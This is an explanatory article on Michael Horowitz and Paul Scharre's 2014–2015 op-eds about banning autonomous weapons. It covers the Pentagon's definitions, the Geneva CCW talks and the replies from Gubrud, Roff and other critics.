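# Michael C. Horowitz and Paul Scharre's 2014–2015 op-eds on killer robots

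## What were these op-eds, and what debate did they enter?

Between November 2014 and June 2015, Michael C. Horowitz, a political scientist, and Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, wrote several short articles for general readers about autonomous weapons, which can pick out and attack targets without further human involvement once switched on. Campaigners call these weapons killer robots and had been asking governments since 2013 to ban them by treaty before armies acquired them. Horowitz and Scharre thought a ban was premature and wanted governments to agree first on what an autonomous weapon is. They argued that more autonomy might spare civilians in some uses, but they also warned about accidents and about soldiers no longer feeling responsible for killing. The two best-known pieces are "Do Killer Robots Save Lives?", in Politico Magazine, and "The Morality of Robotic War", in The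 New York Times.

### The authors and their project

In 2014 Horowitz was an associate professor at the University of Pennsylvania, where he studied how new military technologies spread between countries, and an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on defence policy. In his curriculum vitae, Horowitz (2024) lists a 2013 fellowship in the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and consulting work for the same office from 2014 to 2017. He returned to the Defense Department in 2022 for two years as a deputy assistant secretary.

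Scharre's connection was closer. He worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense from 2008 to 2013, according to The Cipher Brief's short profile *Paul Scharre*, and from 2009 to 2012 he led the working group that produced Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. By 2014 he was a fellow at CNAS and ran its 20YY Warfare Initiative, a programme on future war.

In late October 2014 CNAS (2014) announced a project called Ethical Autonomy, co-directed by Horowitz, Scharre and their colleague Ben FitzGerald. The MacArthur Foundation funded it through its *Center for a New American Security* grants, which include $100,000 over two years for work meant to "inform and shape the debate on autonomous weapons". Matthew Waxman, a law professor and former Defense Department official, recommended watching the project closely. In *New CNAS Program on Autonomous Weapons*,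 Waxman (2014) pointed out that CNAS had strong links to the Defense Department through its leaders and fellows.

Horowitz and Scharre rely on a distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that Scharre's own working group had written into Pentagon policy. The National Interest disclosed this in its author note, but the New York Times gave only the two men's university and think-tank posts. The omission doesn't weaken their argument, but Times readers could easily have taken them for outside observers of the policy.

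### The campaign and the Geneva talks

Representatives of seven non-governmental organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in New York in October 2012 and launched it in London on 23 April 2013. Some of its members had helped win treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. The campaign's launch statement, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), called for a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons, through international treaty and national law. The campaigners' main objection was that it is immoral to hand decisions about killing to machines. They also argued that robots would lack the judgement to tell soldiers from civilians, that it would be unclear who was legally responsible for a robot's actions, that rival states would race to build them, and that governments would go to war more readily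 with fewer of their own soldiers at risk. By the autumn of 2014 the coalition had 53 member organisations.

The talks took place in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement to which states add protocols on particular weapons. Campaigners had a precedent in the CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which member states adopted before any army fielded them. The drawback was that the CCW works by consensus, so a single government can stop a discussion.

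The first meeting on autonomous weapons lasted four days in May 2014. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Nations confront killer robots challenge*, 87 countries attended. Scharre was an invited speaker. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of Experts* lists him in the opening technical session, on whether existing weapons show a trend towards autonomy.

In November the member states had only to decide whether to continue the talks, which both the think tank and the campaigners wanted. Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler (2014), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations*, urged delegates to renew the talks, examine technical questions in more depth and clarify the terminology. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014), in *Substantive Talks on Killer Robots Must Continue*, issued the day before the vote, also asked for more talks, but with a prohibition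 as the "ultimate objective". Human Rights Watch (2014), a founding member of the Campaign, reported that the states agreed on 14 November to meet again the following April.

That second meeting took place in Geneva from 13 to 17 April 2015. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) recorded 90 countries attending, the figure Horowitz and Scharre used, while Morley (2015), in *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes*, gave 88. Morley found wide agreement that states should control weapons able to find and kill targets by themselves, but no consensus on how. The meeting was an informal gathering of experts with a mandate to discuss and report, so it could not have produced a treaty.

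Horowitz and Scharre timed their writing to this calendar. The Politico article came out five days after the November decision, and the Defense One article came out during the April meeting. They also wrote a primer for delegates to that meeting, *Autonomous Weapons at the UN* (2015), with Kelley Sayler, a CNAS researcher.

### The Pentagon's definitions

The op-eds take their vocabulary from the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can "select and engage targets" after someone has switched it on, with no more input from a human operator. The definition expressly covers human-supervised weapons, where a person watches and can call off the attack. For example, the American Patriot air-defence system in automatic mode picks out incoming missiles and fires at them by itself, because an attack may come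 too fast for a crew to approve each shot. The crew's job is to stop it if something goes wrong.

The same glossary defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. The weapon may track possible targets, rank them, time the shot and steer itself in, provided that a person decides what to hit. The directive's example is the "fire and forget" homing munition. A crew might locate an enemy warship and launch a missile towards it. As the missile gets near, its sensor switches on, finds a ship and guides the missile into it. The sensor cannot distinguish the ship the crew selected from any other, so the Pentagon relies on tactics and procedures to make it as likely as possible that the selected ship is the only one in view when the sensor switches on. One of the main disputes over the op-eds was whether this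 is enough to keep such a missile from being classed as autonomous.

The approval a weapon needed depended on its label. Semi-autonomous weapons could go through the department's ordinary approval process. So could human-supervised weapons that defended crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, as long as they did not select people as targets. Almost all other autonomous weapons needed the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before they reached the troops, though some non-lethal systems, such as jammers aimed at equipment, were exempt. The directive did not ban any autonomous weapons outright.

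The Department of Defense's revised directive, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), keeps the definitions but shortens "human operator" to "operator". It also adds an explanation that a specific target group means something like a particular flotilla of enemy vessels, rather than a general type of target.

### The articles

Both men put their names to all six of these pieces.

- 13 November 2014, CNAS: in a press note, Horowitz and Scharre (2014), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, told journalists covering the Geneva meeting that states still lacked a common definition of the thing under discussion.
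- 19 November 2014, Politico Magazine: in "Do Killer Robots Save Lives?" they warned against a ban so wide that it would take in precision-guided munitions, the "smart" bombs and missiles that steer themselves to a target.
- 19 November 2014, War on the Rocks: they introduced the Politico article to a specialist readership in a companion note, Horowitz and Scharre (2014), *Are "precision-guided munitions" really "killer robots"?*
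- 14 April 2015, Defense One: in Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* (2015) they described how autonomous weapons might fail, and recommended mixed teams of people and machines.
- 26 May 2015, The New York Times: in The New York Times' *The Morality of Robotic War* (2015) they opposed a ban based on the technology of the day and asked how people would stay responsible for killing.
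- 26 June 2015, The National Interest: Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *Should 'Killer Robots' Be Banned?*, took up the ban directly, under a summary line about refining the debate first and the need for American leadership.

Defense One's *Michael Horowitz* author page credits the Defense One article to "Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz". Horowitz's curriculum vitae lists that article and the Politico, Times and National Interest articles as work with Scharre. In the same months, the pair wrote other pieces for narrower audiences, including a post on "meaningful human control" that Just Security's *Michael Horowitz* page dates to 19 March 2015.

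### Science fiction, borrowed names and a headline

Both of the best-known articles open with science fiction from film or television. In the opening of the Politico piece, which CNAS reprinted as *Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2014) write that robots who think for themselves on screen are never good news for the humans, "whether the setting is Earth or Caprica". (Caprica is a planet in the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, where machines all but wipe out humanity.) The Times article opens with the army of evil robots in "Avengers: Age of Ultron", a superhero film then in American cinemas. Both articles then turn from fiction to torpedoes, missile defences and self-driving cars.

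This works well as an introduction to an unfamiliar subject, but in Politico it is also part of the argument. Right after the line about Caprica, Horowitz and Scharre write that a coalition of NGOs wants a ban, "fearing such a result". The campaigners had disowned that fear a year and a half earlier. At the London launch, Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and one of their spokesmen, said that killer robots were not "self-willed 'Terminator'-style robots" but computer-directed weapons that, once launched, identify and attack targets with no further human involvement. His description is very nearly the Pentagon's definition. The launch statement does not list a robot uprising among its concerns.

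Still, the campaigners had picked the name, and they must have expected it to make people think of films. The Economist (2019) later called it "an impressive bit of anti-branding" that joins two old fears from science fiction: the peculiarly powerful weapon and the non-human mind. Horowitz and Scharre used the phrase cautiously. In Politico they call it "striking" and immediately ask what a killer robot is, and whether a homing torpedo, a kind of weapon in use since the Second World War, would count as one. In Defense One they attribute the phrase to activists and set it aside with the words "colorful language aside". The body of the Times article does not use it. Scharre was blunter in an interview that February, telling a reporter that the NGOs wanted to ban killer robots "but nobody is sure what that is" (CNAS, *Before Anyone Bans Killer Robots, We Have to Define What They Are*, 2015).

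Politico, Defense One and The National Interest all used "killer robots" in their headlines, though The National Interest put the term in quotation marks. The op-eds therefore drew readers with a term that Horowitz and Scharre considered too vague to legislate on, but it is unclear how far that was their choice. In their War on the Rocks note, they called the Politico headline "a bit more sensational" than the article and added that authors don't get to pick headlines.

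The headline differs from the article in substance as well as tone. "Do Killer Robots Save Lives?" is a question about autonomous weapons, and it leads readers to expect the answer yes. In the companion note, Horowitz and Scharre describe an article about how smart weapons differ from "so-called 'killer robots'" and how precision-guided munitions have reduced civilian suffering over the past generation. By their own account, then, the weapons that saved lives are not killer robots. The good record of weapons aimed by people does not establish that weapons that choose their own targets would also save lives. That conclusion requires a further argument, that the same sensors and computing would help self-targeting weapons limit harm to civilians. Horowitz and Scharre made that argument six months later in the Times but hedged it, writing that greater autonomy "could even reduce casualties in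 war, if used in the right way".

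## Is a smart bomb already a killer robot?

The Politico article argued that a carelessly drawn ban on killer robots would also outlaw smart weapons that spare civilians. In the excerpt published by CNAS, Scharre and Horowitz start with homing munitions such as torpedoes, which have had some autonomy since the Second World War and which nearly every modern military now uses. They say that some activists have blurred the line between these weapons and the robot warriors of the future, and want to ban both. They conclude that such a ban would be a mistake, because precision-guided munitions have greatly reduced civilian casualties. In the excerpt they say this has been true for six decades, but in their companion note in War on the Rocks they claim only the last generation. The shorter period is easier to defend, because American aircraft did not drop guided bombs on a large scale until the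 Vietnam War.

The argument shifts from torpedoes, which find a ship with their own sensors, to precision-guided munitions in general, a much larger group. Many of those don't look for a target at all. A satellite-guided bomb flies to coordinates that a person chose, and a laser-guided bomb flies to a spot that a pilot or soldier is marking with a laser. Bombs like these are largely why an air force can hit one building instead of a whole district, and a rule against weapons that pick their own targets would not ban them. The worry makes more sense for homing missiles, whose sensors do search for something to hit.

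### The fuller version

Three months later Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a CNAS working paper, set out the distinction properly. People use "autonomy", they argue, for three separate things:

- The relationship between person and machine. A machine may stop and wait for a person (a human "in the loop"), act while a person watches and can intervene ("on the loop"), or act when nobody can intervene ("out of the loop").
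- The complexity of the machine, which runs from a toaster to a robot that teaches itself to walk.
- The task. A landmine and a toaster both work by simple switches with nobody in the loop, but the risks are very different.

A weapon's sophistication therefore doesn't determine whether it is autonomous. A missile with software that recognises one particular ship is still semi-autonomous if a person chose that ship. The Israeli Harpy is a fairly crude weapon, but it is autonomous because it flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives into any radar that meets its criteria. Its sensor may be no more sophisticated than the one on HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. But HARM stays in the air for about four and a half minutes, so a crew that fires it without a known radar in front of it wastes the missile. The Harpy can fly for more than two and a half hours, and the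 people who launch it need not know of any specific radar.

Scharre and Horowitz apply the same reasoning to the first homing munition, the German Wren torpedo. It ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Submarine crews fired it at a ship they had already found, so the microphones only corrected their aim. To make this explicit, the working paper rewords the Pentagon's definition so that a weapon is autonomous if it is meant to select and attack particular targets that no person has decided to attack.

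The paper also reports that at least 30 countries were using or developing defences with a human-supervised autonomous mode, such as the American Aegis and Patriot systems, the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Arena, which protects vehicles from rockets. All of these fire at objects, and the crew is close enough to switch the system off by hand, though they may be too slow to prevent the first wrong shot. Weapons that operate without human supervision were much rarer. The paper lists one loitering munition in service, the Harpy, and one unusual sea mine, the PMK-2 of Russia and China, which releases a torpedo when a ship passes.

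Horowitz and Scharre draw a rule of thumb from this. Autonomous weapons, whatever they turn out to be, "generally do not exist today", so a definition that covers wide swathes of existing weapons is "almost certainly wrong".

That rule is hard to reconcile with their own count. Under their definition a Patriot battery in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon, and at least 30 countries had or were developing similar systems. The paper calls these defences a "notable exception", but they are a large one. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, draws nearly the opposite lesson from much the same list. Its *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) cites Aegis, Patriot and the Harpy as evidence that autonomy in lethal weapons is decades old, and criticises the debate for often treating it as something still to come. A treaty that banned everything under Scharre and Horowitz's definition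 would need an exemption for missile defence. So the breadth of a definition does not show that it is wrong, because a treaty can define a class broadly and prohibit only part of it. The Pentagon's directive already counts supervised defences as autonomous but exempts most of them from special review.

### Did activists blur the line?

In the week before the Politico article, the campaigners described the weapons they wanted to ban as future technology. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked for a clear legal line "before fully autonomous weapons are developed", and said that the armed border robots of South Korea and Israel still had a human in or on the loop. Human Rights Watch's *UN Killer Robot Talks Go Forward Slowly* (2014) said the weapons "have not yet been developed". A year later, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) was still asking for a pre-emptive ban on weapons that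 would select targets and use force "without further human intervention". It also asked delegates to ensure that a ban did not hinder useful military applications of artificial intelligence.

Some members were less careful about missiles. In October 2014 Alexander Harang of the Norwegian Peace League, a campaign member, called for a parliamentary debate on the Joint Strike Missile, which Norway was developing for its new fighter jets. The Local's *Norway's 'killer robot' technology under fire* (2014) described the missile as a "so-called" killer robot, though Harang himself had asked for debate and guidelines. A few weeks later, in *Press Note* (2014), Horowitz and Scharre pointed to NGO concern about an American anti-ship missile that the Pentagon classed as semi-autonomous. The language of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots then became looser. In November 2014 it had said that several "robotic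 systems" with various degrees of autonomy were in use. In its press release *Time to Move From Talk to Action on Killer Robots* (2015), it changed "robotic systems" to "autonomous weapons systems" in the same passage, while calling for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous ones.

The best evidence for the charge predates the Politico article and comes from a researcher who was advising the campaign. Marsh (2014), in *Defining the Scope of Autonomy*, examined the Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile in service since 2005. Its radar compares what it detects with a stored signature, rejects cars, buses and buildings, and keeps searching until it finds a match. The Royal Air Force described it as "fully autonomous". Marsh concluded that it met the definitions used by the campaign, by Noel Sharkey and by the UN investigator Christof Heyns. He warned that governments would be much harder to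 persuade about weapons they already owned, and that exempting such missiles, though perhaps possible, would create an awkward loophole. Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist, later called the Brimstone the nearest thing to a fully autonomous weapon in the war in Ukraine, according to RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*.

The working paper also criticizes the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a founding member of the campaign, for its proposed minimum standards for meaningful human control. Scharre and Horowitz say that applying these standards strictly would ban huge classes of weapons going back to the catapult, whose crews often couldn't see what they were hitting. Arms Control Today reported that the campaign wanted to prohibit any weapon system without meaningful human control, and Wareham (2015), in *Report on Activities*, wrote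 that the phrase "simply mirrors our call for a comprehensive ban". If so, the ban's scope depends on how much control is enough, which the campaign had not settled.

Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, did answer the question for one weapon, the Patriot missile system. In Inverse's *Does the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Ignore Killer Robots?*, published around the start of 2017, Chris Jenks, a law professor who had researched drones for the Pentagon, argued that the campaign's definition covered automated defences such as Patriot. In 2003 a Patriot battery had mistaken a British fighter for a missile and killed its two crew. Wareham disagreed, saying that Patriot was "absolutely not" within the proposed ban and that governments would decide the definitions.

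None of these statements is a call to ban smart bombs. Human Rights Watch had criticised the use of unguided rockets against Ukrainian cities in July 2014, and the working paper cites this as a sign that human rights groups want armies to use precision weapons. The paper is also milder than the Politico article. It says that activists' concerns are "usually aimed at potential future weapons", citing among other sources "Missile Systems and Human Control", which the campaign posted five days after the article came out. It criticises activists for having no clear definition, but twelve pages later it lists Human Rights Watch among the organisations whose definitions match the Pentagon's. It is an overstatement to say that campaigners were "pushing to ban" precision-guided munitions, but it is fair to say that they used a definition wide enough to cover some existing missiles and were slow to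 say which ones they meant to exempt.

### Gubrud and Roff reply

Mark Gubrud, a physicist who wanted a ban, also thought the campaigners' vagueness was a mistake, but for the opposite reason. He wanted them to admit that many existing missiles are autonomous. Gubrud (2015), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists just before the April meeting, names Scharre and Horowitz and argues that their distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is untenable.

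Gubrud's main complaint is that "selected by a human" means almost nothing. The directive does not specify whether a person must select a target by name, type, location or behaviour, and the selection can happen before the weapon starts searching. If a human only has to nominate the target, he writes, even the Terminator might count as semi-autonomous. He also rejects Horowitz and Scharre's wish to reserve the word "decision" for people. An anti-ship missile approaching an unknown vessel has to turn noisy radar and infrared signals into a score, and it attacks if the score passes a threshold. The threshold has to be below complete certainty, or the missile would never hit anything, so there is always some chance that it will attack the wrong ship, with no person there to check.

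Gubrud instead defines autonomy by how a weapon operates. In his view, a weapon that completes an attack without further human intervention is autonomous, and hitting the target its crew intended shows only that it has not malfunctioned yet. The working paper's counterargument is that if a homing sensor makes a weapon autonomous, then autonomous weapons are more than seventy years old and "this entire discussion is a lot of fuss for nothing". Gubrud replied that the fuss is about the future, and that each new generation of missiles will do more of the target selection while keeping the old label.

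Shortly before the Geneva meeting, Etopia News published a less measured email in which he put Scharre and Horowitz among those who "don't want any effective arms control". In the Bulletin he calls them prominent advocates for autonomous weapons. Neither description fits their working paper, in which they commend the activists for raising the issue and say only that a ban should wait until the weapons are better understood.

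Heather Roff, a member of ICRAC, had reached a similar view in January. In *Autonomous or "Semi" Autonomous Weapons?* (2015), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, she called the line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons a "distinction without difference". She asked whether the directive's "operator" is the airman who presses the button, the commander who orders it, or perhaps the programmer who picked the data used to train the software to recognise targets. If the programmer counts, an army could call almost anything semi-autonomous.

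Her own examples support her. She lists the Harpy as semi-autonomous because a human chose hostile radars as its target in advance, but Scharre and Horowitz call it autonomous because no human chose the particular radar. The flotilla example in the Pentagon's 2023 revision supports their reading. It also answers part of Gubrud's complaint, eight years later.

Roff (2016) later changed where she drew the line. In *Distinguishing autonomous from automatic weapons*, she argued that a weapon that searches for a signature people programmed into it is merely automatic, and that states should regulate such weapons. She reserved the term "autonomous", and the ban, for weapons that learn and change their own sub-goals while deployed. She also thought it highly unlikely that any state would call torpedoes or cruise missiles autonomous, which is close to what the Politico article had said.

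### The Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile

They disagreed most about Lockheed Martin's Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM). *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill* (Markoff, 2014) described a test off southern California in the autumn of 2013. A bomber launched the missile, and the bomber's pilots directed it for the first half of the flight. The missile then cut contact, chose one of three ships by itself, a 260-foot unmanned freighter, and hit it. According to Gubrud, the missile can also steer around unexpected threats, search for an enemy fleet and plan its final approach to get past the fleet's defences.

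Under both the Pentagon's definition and Scharre and Horowitz's, whether the missile is autonomous depends on the order the crew gave. It is semi-autonomous if they found a group of enemy warships and sent it to attack that group, even though software chose the individual ship. It is autonomous if they sent it to a stretch of sea to attack whatever enemy warships it found. Scharre and Horowitz accept that the same missile could be either on different days, and insist that how a weapon is used matters as well as how it is built. This would be a serious difficulty for a treaty, because an inspector could examine the missile and still not know whether it counted as autonomous.

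The working paper's reassurance about older weapons is also weaker for LRASM. A Wren torpedo or a HARM needed a known target because it could barely search. LRASM is less limited because it can look for a fleet after losing contact with its crew, and the paper classes an earlier American anti-ship missile, a 1980s version of the Tomahawk, among the loitering munitions that select their own targets. Tactics might still confine LRASM to a fleet that people had chosen, but human control over the choice would then depend more on those tactics than on the missile's limits.

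Gubrud considers LRASM autonomous because it finishes the attack without human intervention, and he would ban it. The campaign's wording seems to cover the missile too, although the campaign was describing weapons that did not yet exist and LRASM was about to enter production. In January 2015, Roff placed it near the semi-autonomous weapons but found it unclear who or what made the final choice. Under her 2016 test, it would be automatic unless it learned in flight, and states would regulate it.

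### Would exemptions protect smart weapons?

Gubrud accepted that nobody could plausibly propose banning every existing weapon he counted as autonomous. The simplest solution would be to let states keep what they had, like a gun law with an exception for antiques, but he preferred a treaty that named and described the classes it would permit. Missiles that guide themselves to map coordinates could fall outside it. Defences against incoming missiles could stay if humans supervised them, their range was limited and they were barred from automatically firing back at the attacker. Weapons that do nearly everything themselves would need an accountable operator to approve each attack, and an encrypted record so that others could check. He would ban hunter-killers such as LRASM and the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a cancelled American missile meant to circle over a battlefield looking for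 tanks.

This answers most of the Politico objection. A ban would still allow the guided bombs on which much of the claim about civilians rests, as well as Patriot and Aegis. Including smart weapons in a ban would be a drafting error that negotiators can avoid, and Scharre and Horowitz would need similar exemptions under their own definition. They also agree with Gubrud about the cancelled missile, which the working paper classes as a weapon that selects its own targets.

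The objection still applies to homing missiles that find their target after launch. Gubrud doesn't list them among his exemptions, and he also wants to bar autonomous systems from ever seeking a generic class of target, including one defined by physical characteristics. Read literally, that rule would cover Brimstone, which looks for anything shaped like a tank, and HARM, which looks for a radar signal. Noam Lubell, a law professor, later told a House of Lords committee that it is very difficult to write a definition that excludes homing and anti-radiation missiles that have been in service for decades, according to UK Parliament's transcript. Exempting old models would keep them legal, but negotiators would then have to explain why an upgraded Brimstone is allowed and LRASM is not.

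Britain's use of the Brimstone missile suggests one way to decide. Over Libya in September 2011, British aircraft fired 24 missiles in radar mode at a convoy and destroyed seven or eight vehicles. In Afghanistan, where the fighting was more confused, the rules required a person to monitor each attack until impact, so the Ministry of Defence added a laser seeker that let an operator pick the target. The missile was otherwise mostly the same, and commanders decided how much searching to allow based on where they were using it. A treaty could likewise limit the area and time in which a weapon may search. Scharre and Horowitz use the same criteria to distinguish a HARM from a Harpy.

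The campaigners have since moved in this direction. Stop Killer Robots' *Frequently asked questions* defines autonomous weapons broadly, as those that apply force in response to sensors without direct human approval. The campaign wants a treaty that prohibits weapons that target people or lack meaningful human control, and regulates the rest with limits on time and place, "rather than a full 'ban'".

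## Would more autonomy in weapons mean fewer civilian deaths?

Horowitz and Scharre thought more autonomy might reduce civilian deaths. Their New York Times article addressed a common argument for a ban, that machines can't reliably tell civilians from military targets and so can't comply with the laws of war. They accepted this for some situations but thought it less clear for others, such as shooting down incoming missiles. Either way, they wrote, governments should not ban autonomous weapons "based on the state of the technology today". They argued that the sensors and software that will let a self-driving car avoid pedestrians "could also potentially" let a robotic weapon avoid civilians. They also found it "entirely plausible" that future sensors would be better than people at telling someone holding a rake from someone holding a rifle.

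The claim that autonomy "could" reduce casualties "if used in the right way" is only about what is possible. That is enough to answer someone who thinks machines will never be able to spare civilians, but it doesn't show that armies would build weapons that do, or use them carefully. It also doesn't address the campaigners' main objection, which was moral and did not depend on how good the sensors were.

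The comparison with cars makes the problem look easier than it is. A self-driving car has to avoid everybody, so it doesn't need to identify anyone, whereas a weapon has to hit some people and spare others who may look much the same. Its targets will also try to fool it.

### Half a mile and five feet

As evidence, Horowitz and Scharre point to guided bombs. They write that a bomb in the Second World War had a 50 percent chance of landing within half a mile of its target, while bombs today are accurate to within five feet. To see how large that change is, suppose that bombs scatter around the target in a circular normal distribution, a bell curve that is the same in every direction. If half of them land within a distance R, the chance that any one lands within a distance r is 1 − 2^(−(r/R)²). For the wartime bomb, R is 2,640 feet, so its chance of landing within 100 feet of the target was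 about 0.1 percent. If each bomb missed independently of the rest, an air force had to drop about 700 to have even odds of getting at least one that close.

Horowitz and Scharre don't say what share of modern bombs land within five feet. If half do, a single bomb will land within ten feet about 94 percent of the time, and within 100 feet practically always. One bomb can then do what once took 700, so 699 fewer fall on the surrounding streets. This has plausibly saved a great many civilians.

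But the calculation measures only how close a bomb lands to the point someone chose, not whether they chose well. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, lists some American strikes that went wrong. In August 2021 a strike in Afghanistan killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military misidentified them. A more accurate missile would have killed the same people. In March 2026 an apparent American strike on an elementary school in Iran killed at least 175 people, mainly schoolgirls.

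Horowitz and Scharre add that guidance has saved so many lives that Human Rights Watch has suggested treating any use of unguided weapons in towns as a war crime. The organisation's own statements are narrower. In *Ukraine* (2014), a July report on Grad rockets that had killed at least 16 civilians in and around Donetsk, Human Rights Watch wrote that using "indiscriminate rockets" in populated areas violates the laws of war and "may amount to war crimes". Two weeks later, Human Rights Watch (2014) explained that at full range the most common Grad is accurate only to within a rectangle of 336 by 160 metres, about seven football pitches. When both sides in Ukraine resumed firing Grads, Human Rights Watch (2017) again explained that nobody can aim them well enough to separate a military target from homes and schools. Horowitz and Scharre extended a judgement about one very inaccurate rocket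 to all unguided weapons. The organisation's reasoning does support their general point that armies attacking towns ought to use accurate weapons.

### Choosing the target

In December 2015, Heather Roff objected to the comparison with smart bombs in *Autonomous weapons* (Roff 2015). She argued that a precision weapon only travels accurately to a place that a person has already chosen. An autonomous weapon would choose for itself, so "the very choice of target is the issue". Roff was answering Paulo Santos and Monika Chansoria, who contributed to the same Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists roundtable, and did not mention Horowitz and Scharre. Her description of precision weapons leaves out homing missiles, but it fits the bombs whose accuracy Horowitz and Scharre cite.

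Roff also quotes Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, who says that "'combatant' is not a visual category". A combatant is someone who takes part in the fighting, which may not be visible. In a civil war, a farmer may carry a rifle to protect the farm, while the person directing mortar fire carries only a phone. A sensor that never confused a rake with a rifle would still misidentify both people if it treated carrying a rifle as proof of being a combatant. Horowitz (2016) wrote in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* that robots capable of even the easier task of telling a rifle from a stick still seemed to be "on the horizon".

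The best answer to Russell comes from Nathan Wood, an ethicist in Hamburg, who argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) that the law mostly requires soldiers to respond to things they can see. Regular troops wear uniforms, and people who surrender must show it, for instance by dropping their weapons and raising their hands. Where fighters wear no uniform, soldiers must treat anyone they are unsure about as a civilian until that person joins in the fighting. A machine could follow the same rule by holding fire until someone aims a weapon at its own side. Wood admits that lookouts and people who carry supplies would be hard to detect, and says that a cautiously programmed weapon would not attack them. This would protect civilians but make the weapon less useful, and an army that was losing would be tempted to relax the settings.

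Wood also points out that the vast majority of autonomous weapons in use or development target equipment. Recognising a warship or an incoming missile is much easier than judging a person's role, though some anti-tank weapons may mistake construction or farm machinery for armoured vehicles. The humanitarian case is therefore strongest at sea and in the air, although the fewest civilians are at risk there.

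Wood offers a thought experiment about attacks on people. An enemy headquarters in a city holds soldiers and up to ten civilian staff. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone with object-recognition software would kill all the soldiers but only three to five of the civilians, because the software sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that the attacker would be legally obliged to use the drone, even knowing that it would target some cleaners and secretaries by mistake.

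Wood made up the numbers for the thought experiment, but the result depends more on the choice of alternatives. The drone kills fewer people than the bomb because it carries a gun instead of a large explosive. If a person could fly the same drone by remote control and look at the mop, even fewer civilians might die. Autonomy helps in this example only if a remote pilot is unavailable, perhaps because the enemy is jamming the radio link, or if the pilot would make more mistakes than the software.

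### More accurate weapons, more attacks?

A weapon that kills fewer civilians in each attack could still kill more in total. If it halves the deaths per attack but an army attacks three times as often, civilian deaths rise by half. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology writing on behalf of the campaign, made a similar argument in Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* in August 2015. He wrote that "creating highly efficient automated violence is likely to lead to more violence, not less." He argued that autonomous weapons would put fewer soldiers at risk, so leaders would face less political damage from going to war and there might be more wars.

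Asaro doesn't mention Horowitz and Scharre, and he gives no evidence on how often cheaper or safer weapons have led to war. In 2016 Horowitz replied to the general worry that they do by saying that people had said the same about artillery and manned aircraft. That shows the fear is old, but it could still have been right each time. Horowitz and Scharre didn't dismiss it either, and in the Times they warned against letting leaders and armies "ethically dissociate themselves from the costs of war".

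The claim that automation speeds up attacks within a war has better support. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, describe Project Maven, an American system that sifts large amounts of data and proposes targets. A person still approves each target, but may approve as many as 80 an hour, which leaves 45 seconds for each. An error rate that looks low for one attack can lead to many civilian deaths at that pace.

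### The dignity objection

Some opponents would reject autonomous weapons even if they saved lives. They think people have a right not to be killed unless another person has chosen to kill them, and that a machine cannot make that choice because it doesn't understand what a life is worth. In 2020 Human Rights Watch called handing life-and-death decisions to machines "a step too far" and said technical fixes were not the answer. It noted that none of the nine UN meetings since 2014 had spent much time on better programming. That may show what interested diplomats, but it isn't evidence that better programming would fail.

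In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a working paper published in March 2015, Horowitz and Scharre called a related position "maximalist". On this view, a weapon that complied with all the existing laws of war should still be illegal if people lacked meaningful control over it. They did not say whether they agreed, but they repeated their objection to definitions that rule out accepted weapons, including weapons that make civilian casualties less likely.

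Horowitz discussed the dignity argument at more length a year later. He granted that it "has a moral force" and that there is something unnerving about machines deciding to kill, but he thought the argument "may romanticize warfare". He asked why being shot dead instantly by a machine must be worse than being bludgeoned or burned to death by a person, and pointed to the nearly 60,000 British casualties on the first day of the Somme and the firebombing of Tokyo. These examples weaken the claim that killing by humans is dignified, but they don't settle whether killing by machines adds a further wrong, since one can object to both.

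Horowitz more usefully suggests that the objection is stronger for some weapons than others. If a person launches a missile at a known kind of target, the decision to kill is much the same as today. The problem is greater with an aircraft that flies thousands of miles and decides whom to attack, especially in a city, and greatest with software that plans whole operations. He also gives a case in which dignity and civilian safety conflict. The Israeli Harpy will dive into a radar whether it is on a military base or on top of a school. A more advanced weapon might detect that a radar was on a hospital roof and not attack. It would spare more civilians, but the machine would be making the judgement that defenders of dignity want to keep for people. Horowitz and Scharre took both concerns seriously. In their Times article, they look forward to better sensors but also write, "Humans should be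 making decisions about taking human lives."

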